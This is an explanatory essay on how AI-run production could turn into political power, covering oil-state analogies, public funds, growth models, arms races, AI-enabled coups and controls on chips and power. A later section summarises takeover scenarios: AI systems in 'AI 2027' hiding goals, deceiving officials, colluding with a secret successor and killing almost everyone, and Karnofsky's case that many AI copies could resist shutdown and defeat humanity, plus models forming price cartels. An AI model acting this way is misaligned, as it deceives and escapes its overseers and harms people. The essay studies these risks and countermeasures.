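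A producer could gain the most lasting influence by controlling an essential service. A government can close a bad supermarket chain because other shops will sell food, but it cannot easily close the only operator that knows how to run the power grid. Governments have long dealt with such monopolies by setting their prices, or by appointing an administrator when one fails. But the administrator needs engineers who understand the system, and there might be none after decades of automation.

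### Constitutions, shared ownership and taxes

Existing constitutions are the simplest safeguard for people who lose bargaining power because nobody needs their work. These people would keep their votes and legal rights as long as officials, judges and soldiers were willing to enforce the constitution. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI systems came to draft and interpret the law, ordinary people might find it too complicated to use.

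Broad ownership of capital would give people an income without wages. It is also the condition under which people grow rich in Hanson's growth model. At present, however, the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households own.

A public fund could spread ownership more evenly. If Norway withdrew 3 per cent of its fund each year and divided it equally, each person would get about $9,000 a year. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Giving people their own shares would make such cuts harder, but many might sell them when they needed cash.

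Even a well-protected fund could lose influence if the economy grew very fast. Suppose a public fund owns 20 per cent of all automated capital, and this capital earns 40 per cent a year. The fund pays out half its earnings for people to live on, while private owners reinvest everything. After ten years, the fund would be six times as large but own only 5 per cent of the total. People would be much richer but, in Kulveit and colleagues' terms, relatively disempowered.

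A tax on automated production could pay for public services without the government owning the machines. But the government would then depend on the kind of income that seems to weaken democracy in oil states. In *Oil to Cash* (2011), the development researcher Todd Moss proposed that oil-producing governments give their oil revenue to citizens and then tax part of it back. The same could work for AI, and politicians would have to ask voters for money again, as long as nobody was strong enough to stop the payments.

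Drago and Laine also fear that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its people would fall behind its rivals. Governments can limit such competition by cooperating, and in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. Drago and Laine put more hope in AI that makes people more productive and that individuals control, because it would keep people economically useful for longer.

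### Where the oil comparison fails

Every oil state studied so far has needed human soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could have turned against the government. Research on these states therefore cannot show what happens when a ruler needs almost nobody, and it may understate the danger. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia has tried to diversify, and has loosened some restrictions on women at the same time. Drago and Laine expect rulers whose income comes from AI to have much less reason to diversify.

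Companies cannot move an oil field, and a government can seize the wells. Nationalising oil strengthened governments in their dealings with companies. Data centres and robot factories can go almost anywhere with power and materials, so their owners could threaten to build elsewhere, which would weaken governments' bargaining position.

Other differences from oil states are more hopeful. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which is rich and has long held elections, and Ross's figures suggest that a windfall does much less harm in rich countries than in poor ones. An automated economy would also produce food, houses and medical equipment directly, whereas an oil state has to sell its oil and import much of what its people need. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would be enough to maintain everyone's current standard of living. Rulers or owners might be willing to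 give up that much even if they gained little from it, but people could do little if those rulers or owners changed their minds.

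## Scenarios in which control of production becomes political power

In 1903, a copper company got the law it wanted by closing Montana's mines and putting 15,000 people out of work. But a producer that grew much faster than everyone else might dominate without threatening anyone or taking anything from them. Tom Davidson calls this outgrowing the world, and his *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a country could do it.

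### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Suppose an AI-run producer starts with 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year, which is close to what the Netherlands produces. Its output doubles every year, while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. At the start it is 1/99 the size of everyone else combined. That ratio rises by a factor of 2/1.03, or 1.94, each year, so the producer reaches half of world output after

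ln 99 / ln (2 / 1.03) = 6.9 years

| Starting share | Producer's output doubles | Everyone else's output | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | every year | grows 3% a year | 7 |
| 1% | every two years | grows 3% a year | 14 |
| 1% | every four years | grows 3% a year | 32 |
| 10% | every year | grows 3% a year | 3 |
| 1% | every year | doubles every two years | 13 |
| 1% | every year | doubles every year | never |

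In the seven-year case, the producer would look small for most of the period. It would have 13 per cent of world output after four years and half after seven, when it would be making more than the whole world does now.

These figures assume that the producer can find the materials and land it needs, and that other people keep selling it everything it cannot make for itself. If energy use kept pace with output, the producer would need more than 20 terawatts by the seventh year, as much as all of humanity uses today. Supplying that with Binder's solar film would take an area about the size of Spain, and somebody already owns or governs that land. The figures also assume that, for seven years, rivals do not copy the producer's methods, tax it heavily, close their markets to it or seize its factories.

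A producer that made half of the world's physical goods might earn much less than half of the world's income if the prices of those goods fell as farm prices did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that American farming now accounts for less than 1 per cent of national output. A fast-growing producer could therefore have plenty of steel and robots and still be unable to buy everything it wanted from others.

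Countries that all doubled at the same pace would keep their relative sizes, so Davidson's argument needs a further step. He expects growth to speed up as an automated economy gets bigger, because output can buy more machine labour, which makes more output. In his simplest formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the starting output, *t* is the time in years, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Take two countries that do not trade, one producing 60 units a year and the other 40, and let *k* be 0.005. At first the larger grows at 30 per cent a year and the smaller at 20 per cent. After three years, the larger produces 600 units and the smaller 100, so the larger country's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. The formula can hold only for a while, because four months later it gives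 the larger country infinite output.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

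The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that laggards can copy the leader. They can take apart a robot or learn from a published result, while the leader has to invent everything itself. American AI companies would also want to sell their systems abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. If an American AI system taught workers in Germany to build advanced robots, the robots and factories would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

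A reader commenting on a forum copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, which would be too slow if the leader were advancing at a hundred times the normal speed. The faster the leader grows, the further behind the same delay leaves a follower. A country that copies everything two years late has a quarter of the leader's output if both double every year, but only a sixteenth if both double every six months.

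A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake everyone else within nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. He bets against this happening straight after AGI, although he later judged it more plausible if AI software had first improved very rapidly. If its capital doubled once a year, the company would need almost nine years, and its rivals would probably have equally good AI by then.

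A country that got ahead could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. The largest is sunlight in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

### A state that outproduces its rivals in arms

In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft, compared with about 68,000 in Germany and Japan combined. Automation could produce a much larger imbalance. The first state with capable AI and robots would use them to build factories that build more factories, while a shortage of workers still limited its rivals. Once its industry was several times larger than theirs, the state would switch some of its factories to making drones, missiles and interceptors. Its rivals would then have to accept its terms or fight a war they would probably lose.

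In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Denain and Rivière think drone makers could be producing 100 million to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030. At that rate, making a billion drones would take five to ten years. If output then doubled three more times, it would take about one year.

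Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A rival could still match the leader's arms production for a time by spending a larger share of its own output on arms. If the leader spent 5 per cent, the rival would have to spend 20 per cent. The rival would then have less to reinvest, so the gap would widen, and once the leader was 16 times larger, the rival would have to spend 80 per cent.

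Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That holds only if the extra output comes with better technology. In Binder's calculations, an economy doubles by building more factories of the kinds it already has, which would give its army twice as many weapons of the same quality. Davidson and MacAskill also think authoritarian states may have an advantage in industrial growth, so such a state could lose the race to AGI and still end up with the most industry.

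Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a lead in production would be enough for one state to dominate the others. Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, yet its warheads deter an attack. If a state fired 1,500 warheads and the defenders stopped 99 per cent of them, 15 would still get through. The leading state would need an almost perfect defence, which more factories alone could not guarantee.

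Factory capacity is the decisive resource in an arms race of this kind, along with the energy and materials that factories need. The state could win long before its industry was fully automated, because it could still employ millions of people and buy from allies. It would only need to avoid depending on its enemies for anything it could not replace during a war.

### A small group without soldiers or officials

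In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin, and the German government fled. Civil servants refused to follow the rebels' orders, a general strike cut off the city's electricity and transport, and the coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police restrain governments in a similar way, because they can refuse orders and may withdraw their support from a ruler who harms the people they come from.

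In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen if machines took over these jobs. Ministries and armed forces might adopt AI for innocent reasons, because it is cheaper or because a rival has done so. The danger arises if the systems obey one person, such as a head of state who insists on it as commander-in-chief, or if somebody has secretly made them loyal to an outsider. That person could then use military robots to seize power. Strikes would fail because AI systems would keep the power stations and offices running. The new ruler could later replace even their own supporters.

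A coup might not need many robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so a few thousand capable robots might be enough. Manufacturers already ship far more humanoids than that each year, although none of them could do a soldier's job. The decisive resource is therefore control of the software that runs the robots, and a group that had it could succeed with hardly any industry of its own.

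A company could also gain political power without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how governments could come to depend on advanced AI for critical strategic operations, which would shift power to the companies or individuals who control it.

Established democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal, and armed forces will probably be cautious about adopting fully autonomous weapons. Forethought argues that a war, or fear of a rival, could still rush that decision. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, require AI systems to follow the law, and prevent any one person from directing enough of them to stage a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts now.

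The group could rule without a self-sufficient AI population. Millions of people could still be working, as long as machines had replaced those whose refusal to cooperate could remove the group from power.

### AI systems that run an industry for themselves

AI systems might also use industry for their own aims. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers, describes a fictional American company whose AI systems learn to hide goals that conflict with their instructions. By the end of 2027, senior officials rely on the company's latest system for advice. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing.

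Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and the usual permits do not apply. Human workers come for the high pay and take instructions through phones and glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a joint successor, which secretly serves the aims of the old systems. The successor expands its industry with official permission until 2030, when it kills almost everyone because they are in its way.

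In another ending to the scenario, the company slows down and people stay in control. Kokotajlo and his co-writers present the scenario as one of many possible futures and think the AI progress it describes for 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster.

To reach a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, from the 60,000 humanoids that makers may ship in 2026, output would have to double about every four months. It has recently doubled every five to six months. Humanoid shipments are an imperfect guide, because the scenario includes many kinds of robot and has superintelligent managers convert existing factories. Still, 12 million is above the 5 million to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030, two years later than in the scenario. The scenario's electricity figure looks more realistic. It put the world's AI power demand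 at 38 gigawatts in 2026, roughly what January's 20 gigawatts would become if demand nearly doubled in a year.

Robots and factories are decisive in *AI 2027*, but the AI systems obtain them by winning people's trust. At the end of 2027, before the special economic zones exist, people could probably still shut down the leading system.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people if there were enough of them. He reasoned that, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, whoever trained the first AI able to do any remote job could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed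 forces, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more hardware.

The size of this population depends on how much computing each copy needs. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 1 PFLOP/s, running one copy for a year takes about 3 × 10²² operations, so 300 million copies would need about 10³¹. *AI 2027* estimates that training a leading model in late 2025 takes 10²⁷ operations, enough to run only about 30,000 copies for a year. However, companies have far more computing than a single training run uses. By Carlsmith's estimate, the chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could do the thinking of about 15 million full-time workers, if OpenAI had software as capable as a person.

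Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and leaves why they would to other essays. He accepts that people could hinder the AI systems by switching off the servers, but doubts this would stop so many of them. He answers the objection that software has no body by arguing that AI systems could recruit people and operate machines remotely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise warns that an AI could use robots to gain a foothold in the physical world.

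Computing power is the decisive resource in Karnofsky's argument, at least at first. Cotra reasons that AI systems might not need to be self-sufficient unless they meant to kill everyone.

### What stands in the way

Foreign suppliers could stop many of these scenarios early on. In *AI 2027*, for example, the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in robot motors. An embargo on chips would soon halt expansion, although chips already in use might run for several more years. Forethought argues that a dominant country could withstand a break in trade while it replaced its suppliers. If the break cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. A producer with 1 per cent of world output could not take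 that risk, because it would lose far more than its suppliers would.

Rivals would also have time to act. In the seven-year example, everyone else still produces seven times as much as the newcomer after four years, so together they could close their markets to it or stop supplying it. Three years later, that might no longer work. They could easily hesitate, since many would be making money from the boom. Forethought leaves military intervention out of its analysis of outgrowing. In *AI 2027*, American officials draw up plans to attack Chinese data centres. An early attack of that kind could itself start a major war.

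Competition among AI developers would make it harder for any one of them to dominate. If several companies sold equally good AI, their customers would keep much of the gain, and a government could switch suppliers. Karnofsky argues that this competition would not protect people if the AI systems cooperated against them. Several models formed price cartels in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations, which is a little evidence that competing systems cooperate when it is profitable, but fixing prices is much easier than overthrowing a government.

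Large power plants and factories are hard to hide. Satellites already show where the biggest AI sites are, and a solar farm the size of Spain would be easy to see. But seeing a factory helps only if people object to it. In *AI 2027*, the robot zones grow in full view, and governments let them spread because the economy is booming. Satellite images also can't show whose orders the robots inside a factory follow.

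### Controls on power, chips and sites

Governments can limit an AI-run organisation's material base without understanding its software. Grid operators, for example, can refuse a connection or reduce the supply. Most of the powers governments could use exist for other reasons. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers, such as data centres, to cut their demand in a grid emergency to prevent blackouts. Control through the grid will weaken as more sites build their own gas plants, although those plants still need permits and pipelines.

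Data-centre permits have become harder to get in some places and easier in others. President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up permits for large data centres, but Texas paused approvals in August 2026.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, licences for some of them, such as Nvidia's H200, but Chinese companies were still short of advanced chips late in the year. The government has also applied export controls to software. Binder notes that it temporarily restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Export controls hold back only other countries, so they help the country that imposes them pull ahead. Forethought thinks that if anyone outgrows the rest of the world, it will most likely be a bloc of the United States and its allies that has extended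 these controls.

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, meter its power and check what a robot factory makes, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants. In late 2026 no treaty gave international inspectors that right. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American diplomats consider nuclear treaties a possible starting point for an AI treaty, but the United States turns down China's offers of one because it is ahead in AI.

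Competition law is poorly suited to stopping a company that gains power by outgrowing its rivals. American law lets a company win a monopoly by making better or cheaper products. It forbids only gaining or keeping one by unfair means. Cases also take years. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. A producer that doubled in size every year would have grown about 30-fold in that time.

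### Whether restraint would last

Binder thinks that regulation would slow an automated economy but very probably not stop it, because one could be built almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If one American state banned the robots, its neighbour would take the business, and the same would happen between countries. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from acquiring the technology, and the temptation to break the agreement would never fade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point, that only a few countries would need to break ranks.

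The argument is strongest once many countries can make their own chips and robots. Until then, a country that wanted to break with the others would need chips from TSMC or lithography machines from ASML, so a few governments acting together could hold it back.

Fear of becoming the next target might also encourage restraint. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them joined together and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start, although he thinks a shared ideology could persuade a coalition to take the risk.

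Nuclear weapons offer a partly encouraging precedent for restraint. Only nine countries have them, more than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, although many others could have built them. But an agreement to forgo an automated economy would be harder to keep, because such an economy would make its owner rich, whereas a nuclear arsenal costs its owner money.
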